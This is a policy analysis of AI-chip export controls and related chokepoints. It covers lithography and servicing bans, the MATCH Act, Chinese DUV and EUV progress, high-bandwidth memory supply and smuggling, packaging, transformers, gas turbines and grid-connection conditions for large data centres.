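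Allied governments have fewer legal powers to restrict exports than Washington. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes export systems built around international lists of goods related to weapons. Adding an item to the main list, the Wassenaar Arrangement, requires the agreement of every member, including Russia, and can take three years. The Dutch got around this in 2023 with a provision of EU law that lets a member state impose its own controls for reasons of public security. CSIS therefore attributes the differences between allied and American rules partly to how willing allies are to act. Allies also have reason to be cautious about China, whose ambassador to the Netherlands warned in 2022 that Dutch alignment with the United States would have consequences.

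### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

The United States has no lithography company comparable to ASML, so its control over ASML's sales depends on the foreign direct product rule, which also covers Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. The rule applies to a foreign item if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or if it was made with equipment that is itself such a product.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin integrated circuit. A chip counts as American-origin if American machines helped make it. CSIS notes that this covers practically every chip in the world. An ASML machine contains many chips, and its light source comes from Cymer, a California company that ASML owns.

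The legal claim is therefore very broad, but the United States has held back from using it against its closest partners. The December 2024 extension exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own. Fedasiuk and Torres would remove that protection only if diplomacy failed, because the allies could see it as overreach and China would probably retaliate. Since then Washington has made no substantive change to its controls on chipmaking tools, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

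### Servicing and the MATCH Act

Immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often sends its own engineers to Chinese factories to do it. Since October 2022, American citizens and companies have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, but the allies have no equivalent rule for their engineers. A ban on servicing would be the only lithography measure that affects machines already in China.

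FDD Action argues that such a ban could make Huawei's machines obsolete within a few years. That looks optimistic, because Chinese factories already use independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running, and sellers were auctioning used ASML equipment on an Alibaba site in October 2025. If the whole AI programme needs five to 13 of several hundred machines, the rest can supply spare parts for a long time, and factories that make ordinary chips would run short first. But multi-patterning depends on very precise alignment, so a machine that slowly drifts out of calibration will fail at 7 nm while it can still print 28 nm chips. Nobody outside ASML and its customers has good evidence on how fast that would happen.

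The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would combine a ban on sales with a ban on servicing. It would prohibit exports of immersion machines to anywhere in China and name five companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. An amendment removed a ban on one type of etching tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. If allies did not adopt matching controls within 150 days, the Commerce Department would have to apply American law to their equipment.

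The Dutch government objects mainly to that last step. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The financial cost would also fall mostly on the allies. JP Morgan estimates the controls would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). ASML's finance chief says the limits would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster.

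In early December 2026 the MATCH Act was still part of the annual defence bill, but Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported his comments on 8 December, as the Dutch trade minister was preparing to argue against the act in Washington. Even if Congress passed it at the end of December, the allies' 150 days would run until late May 2027.

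### China's own machines

Reports of Chinese breakthroughs often treat prototypes as products, so the table groups the machines by the stage they have reached.

| Machine | Stage in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| SMEE's SSA600, a dry DUV machine | Volume production | Prints 90 nm features, too coarse for AI chips |
| Aishengna's immersion DUV machine | About five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027 | Factories are still testing it |
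| Langdao Silex's EUV light source | Prototype | 15 watts of power, and no machine around it |
| The EUV machine in Shenzhen | Prototype that generates light | No working chips reported; weak optics |

China is further along with immersion DUV. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had begun mass production (Potkin, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*). Aishengna had taken in teams from SMEE, the state lithography company, and Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. Its five machines a year are about 4 per cent of ASML's output, and the first ones are going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing on production lines. JP Morgan's analysts pointed out that making a handful of tools is different from making tools that stay accurate over thousands of wafers. The machine's speed and alignment accuracy are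 not public.

The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's test machine to a 2008 ASML model, according to Tom's Hardware. Aishengna's machine can reportedly print 28 nm features in one exposure and reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. Many of its critical parts come from Japan, and delays there have held output to about five machines this year. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Financial Times finding that the main Chinese machine uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Controls on components could therefore still slow China's programme.

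Twenty machines are few for a whole chip industry, but they could make a large share of Huawei's AI chips. If the machines planned for 2027 worked half as well as ASML's, they could make about 12 million passes a year, enough for most of the 1.6 million dies even at 116 passes a wafer. That performance is far from certain, since SMIC does not expect to use its test machine in regular production before 2027. Still, China could stop depending on ASML for Huawei's AI chips long before it could supply all its factories with its own machines.

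China is much further from making its own EUV machines. Former ASML engineers completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025, partly with components salvaged from older ASML machines. It produces EUV light, but by the latest accounts it had made no chips. The Chinese government wants working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. The researchers have struggled most to get optics as precise as Zeiss's.

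In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed an EUV light source that it says uses 90 per cent Chinese parts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it produces 15 watts. ASML's production sources deliver about 600. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, so, all else being equal, a machine that prints 75 wafers an hour with ASML's source would print about two with this one. That is around 800 finished 3 nm wafers a year at 20 EUV exposures each. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different method.

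Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said China announced an older type of lithography machine a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of a factory using it in mass production. To meet its target of working chips by 2030, China would have to get there from first light in about five years, while ASML took 18. Unlike ASML, though, China can copy a working machine and hire people who helped build it. It is plausible that China will make a few working chips by 2030, but not that it will have factories full of its own EUV machines by then.

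### Chips that already exist

Refusing to sell or repair a lithography machine has no effect on the chips that China already has, whether Nvidia or Huawei made them.

Tool controls can also miss chips that other countries make. Most of the AI chips that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 used dies it had stockpiled from TSMC, so limits on SMIC's machines had little effect on them. A country with no advanced lithography machines can still import chips or rent them abroad. Lithography controls therefore work only alongside controls on finished chips.

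Controls on new lithography machines would also take effect slowly. Machines already in Chinese factories will print most of the chips that China makes in 2027 and 2028, whatever Congress decides about new ones. A ban on new machines would therefore do almost nothing to limit an AI system that a rival might train within that time. A servicing ban might reduce output by then, if the machines lost their alignment quickly.

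## The case for controlling high-bandwidth memory

China already owns enough lithography machines to print Huawei's AI processors, but each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China makes very little of it. An export ban on HBM can therefore limit China's own production of AI chips, and it takes effect sooner than a ban on new machines.

Three companies make about 97 per cent of the world's HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States (AI Frontiers, *High-Bandwidth Memory*, 2026). The two governments could together stop nearly all sales. South Korea's cooperation matters most, because SK Hynix and Samsung took more than four-fifths of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Reuters, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026).

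A ban would do little harm outside AI, because almost all HBM goes into AI chips. It would also cost the sellers little now. Epoch AI reports that all three sellers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and that customers had offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. A ban would have cost Samsung more in 2024, when it was struggling to sell its HBM to Western chip designers and found its buyers in China.

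China's own requests also support the case for controlling HBM. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Beijing used trade talks to ask Washington for looser HBM controls, but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. They write for SemiAnalysis and want tighter controls, but the request fits the shortages that Chinese chipmakers have had since.

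### Why a processor waits for its memory

To build an HBM stack, the manufacturer drills tiny holes through DRAM dies, fills them with metal to form vertical wires (through-silicon vias), and stacks eight or 12 dies so that the wires line up. A logic die at the bottom passes data between the stack and the processor. The stack sits right beside the processor, which leaves room for many wires between them. An HBM3E stack, the generation before HBM4, has 1,024 data wires, while a memory module in an ordinary server has 64.

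Memory speed can limit how fast a chip runs a language model. The processor in Nvidia's H200 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the chip's memory delivers 4,800 gigabytes a second. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it has to read its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes and needs two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The memory can therefore supply 2.4 trillion weights a second, enough for 4.8 trillion operations, or about 0.5 per cent of what the processor can do.

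Operators get around this by serving many users at once, since the processor can read each weight once and use it for all of them. About 200 simultaneous users would keep this processor busy. But the model also stores a record of each user's conversation and rereads it for every token, so each additional user adds memory traffic. A faster processor with the same memory would generate answers hardly any faster.

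When a model reads the user's question, it processes all the tokens together, so it uses each weight it loads from memory in far more calculations than when it writes the answer. The processor's speed, rather than the memory's, therefore limits how fast the model reads. Engineers call the reading stage prefill and the writing stage decode.

### How scarce each component is

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of chip components went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It inferred how many chips of each type the companies sold, mostly from revenue, and multiplied by the memory, packaging and silicon in each chip. It then adjusted for parts that fail and for the weeks between using a component and shipping the chip.

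To estimate supply, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from advanced wafers by an estimated price per wafer, then scales up the result to account for TSMC's share of the market. It takes the size of the HBM market ($35 billion in 2025) from Micron and packaging capacity from analysts' reports. It runs the calculation many times, drawing uncertain inputs from plausible ranges, and reports the median.

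| Component | Four designers' share of supply, late 2024 | Late 2025 | Share of component cost, early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 64% | 97% | 52% | 63% |
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 84% | 19% | 15% |
| Advanced logic wafers | 7% (whole year) | 10% (whole year) | 14% | 13% |
| Other parts | not estimated | not estimated | 15% | 10% |

Epoch AI has also published slightly higher figures for 2025 as a whole, with over 90 per cent for both HBM and packaging and about 12 per cent for logic. The difference between the two sets of figures is far smaller than the gap between memory and logic. Figures for single quarters are less reliable than the yearly totals because they depend on guesses about when companies bought their memory.

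Export controls caused part of the rise in the HBM share. Chinese companies were large buyers in 2024, and when the United States cut them off, the American designers bought that supply instead.

The cost figures have wide margins of error. Epoch AI estimates memory's share at 63 per cent, with a range of 54 to 73 per cent if every price is at its least favourable extreme. Spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Newer chips carry much more HBM. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200.

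### Packaging as a chokepoint

Advanced packaging is a chokepoint for much the same reasons as HBM, and in early 2025 the four designers took 99 per cent of TSMC's capacity for it. Mistakes are also most expensive at this stage, since a failed package usually wastes the processor and memory that TSMC has already attached.

TSMC's expansion then relieved the shortage. Its capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and analysts expected around 100,000 by the end of 2026. The four designers' share of that capacity fell below 90 per cent from the spring of 2025, although the version that Blackwell chips need stayed scarce for longer.

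Packaging is a weaker lever than memory against China in particular, because Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu are already developing the difficult steps, including stacking memory. The quality of their packaging will still matter, because Huawei expects to get most of its performance gains up to 2028 from putting more silicon in each package.

Packaging firms are also useful as checkpoints. Until November 2026, a Chinese-designed chip needed no licence if a foundry or an approved packaging firm certified that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule that restricted remote access to chips also ended this arrangement for designers based in mainland China, Macau and several other places, according to *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 经济观察报. The change affects designs at 16 nm and below, including many chips for phones and cars. Designers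 now have to get an official classification in advance, wait for a licence or find a factory in China.

### The ban of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 BIS announced that exporters would need a licence to sell HBM to China from the end of the month. The rule covers stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. HBM2E, the generation in many of Huawei's chips, delivers about 4. The foreign direct product rule extends the licence requirement to HBM made in Korean factories.

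American officials had signalled the ban for about nine months, and Chinese companies bought memory in the meantime. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline, and that other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million. AI Frontiers gives the same total but counts 6 million Samsung stacks before the announcement and the same 7 million after it.

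Epoch AI's supply figures allow a partial check of the estimate. In the last quarter of 2024, about $2.65 billion worth of HBM, over a third of the world's supply, went to buyers other than the four American designers. Seven million 16-gigabyte stacks would have cost $1.3–1.7 billion at the prices of the time, so the estimate is plausible.

Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips if every package worked, or 1.1 million if only 70 per cent did. Even so, the month's notice alone let China import more than the roughly 6 million stacks needed for Huawei's entire 2025 output of AI chips, based on SemiAnalysis' production figures. The ban did not limit Huawei's production until that stock ran low, and Epoch AI expected the last of it to go into chips in 2026.

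The rule also had a gap, because it banned separate stacks but covered finished packages according to their processors. Traders therefore exported memory attached to nearly useless processors and removed it in China. Patel and colleagues thought this trade had stopped in 2025, because the revenues of the firms involved had returned to normal. But *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that it was still going on in November 2026. That report relied on anonymous dealers and gave no volumes, and Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the rules.

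A broker told The Information that an HBM3E unit costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, probably needs four, judging by its memory capacity and bandwidth. Four would cost about $16,000, and Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that Huawei was quoting over $37,000 for the card in September. The ban has made China's supply expensive and unreliable but has not stopped it.

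### CXMT's progress

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, is the country's best hope of replacing Korean HBM. In early 2026 it was making second-generation HBM, which the Korean companies first produced in 2016. By the end of August it was producing small quantities of HBM3E, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*.

In late October Reuters' sources said CXMT would begin limited production within two months, although only 20–30 per cent of its HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

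One bad layer can ruin a whole stack of high-bandwidth memory, so small differences in the success rate per layer greatly change how many stacks work. If each layer of a 12-layer stack succeeds 97 per cent of the time, about 69 per cent of the stacks work. At 90 per cent, only 28 per cent do. CXMT could therefore be quite close to SK Hynix on each layer and still throw away most of its stacks. Modest improvements per layer would also raise its output quickly.

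AI Frontiers estimated in February 2026 that Chinese companies would make about 7 million HBM "dies" that year, enough for about 600,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. This forecast needs correcting, because the arithmetic works only if "dies" means finished stacks. At eight stacks per chip, with 70 per cent of the chips working, 7 million stacks would be enough for 612,000 chips. Seven million dies would make fewer than 900,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for only about 77,000 chips at the same yield.

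The figure of seven million stacks also now looks far too high. Patel and colleagues had forecast about 2 million for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese producer, would supply enough for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, or roughly a million stacks at four per chip.

CXMT's size makes it a bigger threat to HBM controls in the longer run. It took 10 per cent of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and it could convert some of its ordinary DRAM production to HBM. Patel and colleagues calculate that, once CXMT has the necessary equipment and yields, less than half of China's wafer capacity for memory could produce tens of millions of HBM stacks.

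American controls cover some of that equipment, but CXMT had probably stockpiled enough to keep making HBM through 2026 or 2027. AI Frontiers reports that Japanese lobbying on behalf of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron helped keep CXMT off the Entity List, the main American blacklist. The 2024 controls also omitted machines for hybrid bonding, a way of joining dies that future generations of HBM will probably need.

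### Doing without HBM

A buyer who cannot get the latest HBM can use more of an older kind. Huawei's 910C gets about 3,200 gigabytes a second from eight stacks, while its 950DT reaches 4,000 and may use only four. Older stacks take up more room in the package for the same bandwidth, and Huawei cannot put its leftover HBM2E into a chip designed for the newer kind.

Ordinary memory is a more important substitute. Huawei's Ascend 950PR has the same processor as the 950DT, but Epoch AI infers from its bandwidth and a photograph that it uses something like LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones, which CXMT makes in large amounts. Huawei calls the memory a proprietary form of HBM and has not said who makes it. It delivers 1,600 gigabytes a second, half the 910C's figure. Huawei sells the chip for prefill, where slow memory matters least, and keeps scarce HBM for chips that generate answers.

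Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how much difference this makes.

| Huawei chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Not HBM, probably similar to LPDDR | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and some smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total is 1.5 million chips, with the computing power of about 880,000 H100s on paper. A 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, so the chips without HBM supply over 40 per cent of the total computing power. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They were right about chips with HBM, if Epoch AI's estimate is accurate, but Huawei made up the shortfall with a design that does not need HBM.

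Chips that use LPDDR instead of high-bandwidth memory are less useful than their number suggests. Patel and colleagues consider LPDDR unsuitable for running leading models at scale and for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates large numbers of answers during training. Both involve a lot of decode, the stage in which a model produces its answer. A Chinese developer could use 950PRs to read questions and 950DTs to answer them, but the supply of 950DTs would still limit how many answers it could produce.

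Software can also reduce the need for memory. Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 cuts the data the processor has to read by three-quarters. But Nvidia's customers can do the same, so this lets China do more with its chips without narrowing the gap.

### Whether memory or logic limits Huawei

Memory now limits Huawei's most capable chips. Prices for the 950DT rose by 20–50 per cent in two months in 2026, and Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM. According to The Information, Huawei has also asked some customers to find the memory for its next flagship themselves, which it would have no reason to do if it were short mainly of processors.

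Chinese sources also describe a shortage of logic chips. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) describe 15 Chinese designers competing for SMIC's production lines. In *华为AI芯片，不够卖了*, 金角财经 (2026) quotes Huawei executive Yu Chengdong acknowledging that China's advanced factories cannot meet demand for both phone chips and AI chips.

These accounts are compatible, because logic capacity can move between products. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at about 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Huawei's reported plan would take about 133,000 wafers a year, less than a fifth of that capacity. Huawei or the Chinese government could shift more of it from phones to AI chips. China has no comparable pool of HBM to divert. For the 950PR, which does not need HBM, the shortage of logic probably matters more.

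Logic chip production could become a tighter limit in 2027. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have room for AI chips partly because other Chinese phone companies were still using TSMC. The November rule on Chinese designs at 16 nm and below could send some of those orders to Chinese factories, where they would compete with Huawei's for capacity.

Epoch AI expects the limit to move over time from memory supply to the performance of each chip. It estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same two years, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine, because TSMC's transistors are denser and its packages larger.

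Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese HBM. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Keeping Korean memory out of China would therefore still make a large difference to Huawei that year, but by then lithography controls would account for more of its remaining gap with Nvidia.

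## The case for controlling power equipment and grid connections

Controls on chips, tools and memory limit how much computing hardware a country can get. Restricting electricity would affect the chips already in use as well as new ones. A government could withhold the equipment that generates or carries power, mainly large transformers, switchgear and gas turbines. This looks like a promising lever because buyers wait years for that equipment. A government could also decide which data centres may connect to the grid, and on what terms. That looks promising too, because a data centre that wants hundreds of megawatts already has to ask permission.

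### Why buyers wait years for a large transformer

Power is voltage multiplied by current, and a power line loses energy in proportion to the square of the current. At ten times the voltage, a line carries the same power with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss. Grid companies therefore move electricity at hundreds of thousands of volts, and a transformer lowers the voltage where a large site connects to the grid.

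The transformer has copper coils around a shared steel core. Alternating current in one coil creates a magnetic field that reverses 100 or 120 times a second, and the changing field drives a current in the other coil. The ratio of the voltages equals the ratio of the number of turns in each coil, so a unit that takes in 345,000 volts and delivers 34,500 has ten times as many turns on the grid side. At 300 MVA, it draws about 500 amps on each of its three phases and delivers about 5,000.

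A transformer's core loses some energy as heat every time the magnetic field reverses. Grain-oriented electrical steel, a silicon steel whose crystals line up in one direction, keeps this loss low because it magnetises easily along that direction. It accounts for more than a fifth of a large transformer's cost, according to the International Energy Agency's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025). The steel's price doubled between 2021 and 2023.

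Manufacturers design each large transformer for the voltages, load and space at one site, so they cannot keep finished units in stock, and one site's spare often does not suit another. They build only about 1.3 units per design, and the largest weigh about 400 tons, according to *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026), a US Energy Department presentation. Factories are also slow to expand. In pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026), a Hitachi Energy executive said that factory machinery can take two to four years to arrive and that new engineers need time to learn custom design.

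Demand for transformers grew faster than factories' capacity to make them. *Making the connection* (2025), by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, found that American demand for generator step-up transformers, which raise the voltage of a power station's output, rose by 274 per cent between 2019 and 2025. New solar and wind farms caused much of that growth. Estimates of the wait for a transformer differ, partly because they cover different sizes and regions. The longest comes from The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*, and one of the shortest from Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook*.

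| Equipment | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers, 2024 survey | Up to four years | IEA |
| Power transformers, US average, mid-2025 | 128 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| Generator step-up transformers, US average, mid-2025 | 143 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| Switchgear, US average, mid-2025 | 44 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| Largest transformers, US, 2026 | Three to five years | The Next Web |
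| Largest transformers, 2026 | More than 24 months | Rystad Energy |
| Most other power transformers, 2026 | More than 12 months | Rystad Energy |

Some of the wait may come from how buyers order. Patrick Tarver, a broker interviewed in POWER's *Transformers in 2026*, denies that there is a shortage. He says he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings, and that utilities wait longer because they buy only from familiar manufacturers. Tarver earns a margin of 12 to 15 per cent on what he sells, so he has a reason to tell customers that supply exists. POWER could not confirm his account, but the shorter waits Rystad reports are consistent with it. The Next Web reports that some buyers book slots with several manufacturers at once, which makes the backlog look bigger than it is.

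The case for controlling power equipment is weaker than a three-year queue at one manufacturer suggests, because a buyer refused by that manufacturer might find a replacement sooner.

### China has more of the factories than the West

No company dominates transformer manufacturing the way ASML dominates advanced lithography. Dozens of companies make the smaller units that serve streets and buildings. The US Energy Department counted 34 in the American market in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers*. Fewer companies make the largest units, but they are spread over many countries. The IEA valued world trade in power transformers at $13.5 billion in 2023, of which China accounted for a quarter, and South Korea, Türkiye and Italy together for another quarter.

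China's share of the world's transformer factory capacity is much larger than its share of the transformer trade. According to *Role as transformer producer enhanced* (Zheng, 2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, the IEA estimates that China has about 60 per cent of the world's capacity. Both figures could be right if Chinese factories mainly supply China's own grid, which is expanding quickly. Either way, a Western ban on selling transformers to China would hardly affect the country.

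The United States is more exposed. Wood Mackenzie expected imports to make up 80 per cent of American power transformer supply in 2025, according to T&D World's *Report Warns of Worsening Transformer Shortages Amid Rising U.S. Power Demand*. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers to Ensure Reliability* (2024), a draft report by NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, called the dependence on foreign transformers and electrical steel a significant national security risk.

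A Chinese export ban would nonetheless do the United States less direct harm than those numbers imply, because American buyers import mainly from Mexico, Europe and South Korea. The indirect harm could be greater, because Latin America gets nearly two-thirds of its imported transformers from China and would compete with American buyers for Korean and European ones if it lost that supply. Washington is already discouraging the use of Chinese equipment through a 2025 budget law that restricts it in energy projects claiming federal tax credits.

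The countries that could jointly restrict the supply of chips could not do the same for transformers without China. If the United States and Europe refused to sell transformers to a data centre in the Gulf or South-East Asia, its owner could order them from a Chinese factory.

Grain-oriented steel is not a much better point of control. Steelmakers in China, Japan, South Korea, Europe and the United States all produce it, and buyers can switch to buying products made from it. After the United States put tariffs on steel in 2018, imports of the raw steel fell, and American manufacturers bought finished cores from Mexico and Canada instead. An export control on the steel would have to cover cores and complete transformers too. The HBM ban left the same kind of gap for finished packages.

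### AI companies would feel a shortage last

The same kinds of transformers supply AI data centres, hospitals, factories and homes. Data centres of all types bought less than 2 per cent of American electrical equipment around 2020, and Wood Mackenzie expects them to take up to 40 per cent by 2030, according to Channel Dive. Other buyers would still make up most of the market, whereas nearly all HBM goes into AI chips.

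AI companies can also outbid other buyers for transformers. In a model of tariff costs, Wood Mackenzie prices a US-made 20 MVA step-up transformer at roughly $1.4 million. At that price per MVA, the five 300 MVA units needed to connect a one-gigawatt site, including one spare, would cost about $105 million. That is probably too high, since large transformers usually cost less per MVA than small ones. Even so, $105 million is only about 0.2 per cent of the $47 billion that Foxconn's chairman gave as the cost of a one-gigawatt Rubin site.

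An operator could pay ten times the price for this equipment and add only 2 per cent to its $47 billion bill. Spread over five years, that bill comes to nearly $800 million a month, so the higher price would be worth paying if it opened the site five weeks sooner. A school district or a rural utility could not justify that price in the same way. Operators are already paying extra. Ben Boucher of Wood Mackenzie says in T&D World's *Data Centers Project to Pump $65B into Electrical Equipment Market Despite Challenges* that manufacturers have gone back to customers with year-old orders and demanded 20 per cent more to keep to the schedule.

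A general squeeze on transformer supply also seems unlikely to constrain AI. Wood Mackenzie expects American data-centre capacity to rise from 24 gigawatts to 110 by 2030. Connecting the additional 86 gigawatts would take about 90 GVA of large transformers (1 GVA is 1,000 MVA), and smaller transformers on site would bring the total to at least 180 GVA. Rystad Energy expected nearly 200 GVA of new transformer manufacturing capacity to open worldwide in 2026. If that is a yearly rate, one year's output from the new factories would be about enough for all the growth in American data centres to 2030. However, new factories take time to reach full output, and not all of them can make the largest units.

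The shortage should also ease as factories open. Hitachi Energy plans to open a $457 million plant in Virginia by 2028, and Siemens Energy expects its first American factory for large transformers to start production in early 2027. Wood Mackenzie forecasts that the American shortfall in generator step-up transformers will shrink from more than 700 units in 2025 to about 140 in 2030. According to Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*, Rystad reports that some prices and waits may already have peaked as buyers turn to manufacturers with spare capacity in Türkiye, China, South Korea and India.

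Buyers have some options when transformers are scarce. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* reports that some developers are refurbishing old transformers to use until new ones arrive. Others pay for factory slots before they have chosen a site, which is possible only if they standardise the design. A site can also use ten 100 MVA transformers instead of four 300 MVA ones. This takes more land and switchgear, but more factories can make the smaller units.

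To hold back AI without depriving hospitals of transformers, a government would therefore have to ration them by customer. It could do that for domestic sales, but it would then be regulating data centres, which it can do more directly by controlling their grid connections.

### Gas turbines, switchgear and power made on site

Gas turbines come closer to being a real chokepoint. The exhaust that spins a large turbine's blades is hotter than the melting point of their metal, so manufacturers cast cooling channels inside the blades. Few companies can do this at scale. GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan make most of the world's largest turbines.

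All three have long order books. GE Vernova's backlog reached 100 gigawatts in early 2026, and The Next Web reports that some manufacturers have sold their output of certain models into the next decade. Mitsubishi has about five years of orders. Three allied governments could in principle agree not to supply a given country.

The agreement would have little effect on China, which gets only a few per cent of its electricity from gas and has plenty of coal, hydroelectric and solar power. It could affect countries that plan to run AI data centres on gas, such as those in the Gulf. But turbines can also be diverted after they are sold. Siemens said in 2017 that four turbines it had sold for a power station in southern Russia were in Crimea, where EU sanctions barred it from supplying them. The seller does keep some influence after delivery, as ASML does with its machines, because large turbines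 need regular maintenance and the manufacturer's parts.

Switchgear, the equipment that isolates faults and routes power around a site, is a weaker lever because many companies make it and every large building needs it. Some suppliers have sold out through 2028, but the average wait in the United States was about a third as long as for a large transformer.

On-site generation can replace a grid connection. A generator typically produces power at 11,000 to 25,000 volts, close to what a data centre distributes internally, so an operator that builds its own plant may not need the largest transformers, but the turbines it needs instead also have long queues. Smaller turbines, gas engines and fuel cells are less efficient but often arrive sooner. The AI company xAI ran its Memphis site partly on gas turbines it brought in while waiting for grid capacity. ESS News reports that other large developers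 are considering the same approach to avoid the queues.

A data-centre operator that generates its own power avoids both the grid operator's conditions and the transformer shortage. A government could still regulate it through planning permission, air-pollution permits or the gas supply, but a different agency usually handles each of these.

### Permission to connect

A company that wants a large grid connection applies to the utility or the grid operator. Engineers model how the load would affect the network, the utility works out which lines and substations it must upgrade and who pays for them, and the project joins a queue. In many places an inspector must also approve the building's electrical work before the utility turns on the supply.

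An authority that can move a project forward in the queue for a grid connection has leverage over operators, because the wait is longer than four years in several major markets. In the United States, developers of projects totalling about 600 gigawatts are still looking for power, while projects totalling 183 gigawatts have signed construction or supply agreements with utilities, according to T&D World.

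The first argument for using this power on AI is that it would give governments information. Before connecting a very large data centre, the authorities could require its owner to disclose who will use the computers, whether they will train or run the most advanced models, whether foreign customers will have access, and what backup power and shutdown procedures the site has. Governments would then already have a list of the largest AI sites if an emergency left no time to compile one.

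An AI safety or cybersecurity agency would check the owner's statements and certify them, because grid engineers cannot judge whether an AI model is safe. The utility would rely on the certificate as it already relies on the building inspector's approval. The result could determine the size of the connection, its place in the queue and the right to expand. It could also determine whether the supply is firm, which the utility guarantees, or interruptible, which it can cut at busy times.

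Operators would also have to report major changes after connection, such as new chips or new customers. In an emergency, the authorities could reduce or cut off their power. Supporters see these rules as an addition to controls on chips and models. Smuggled chips still need a building with power, so grid rules might catch some that export controls miss.

Disclosure is the most practical part because it requires little of the operator and uses an existing process. Its weakness is that a data centre's use can change far faster than its wiring. A cloud company may have hundreds of customers and rent the same GPUs to a hospital one week and an AI developer the next. Officials would learn little from the company's four-year-old application unless somebody kept checking how the data centre was used.

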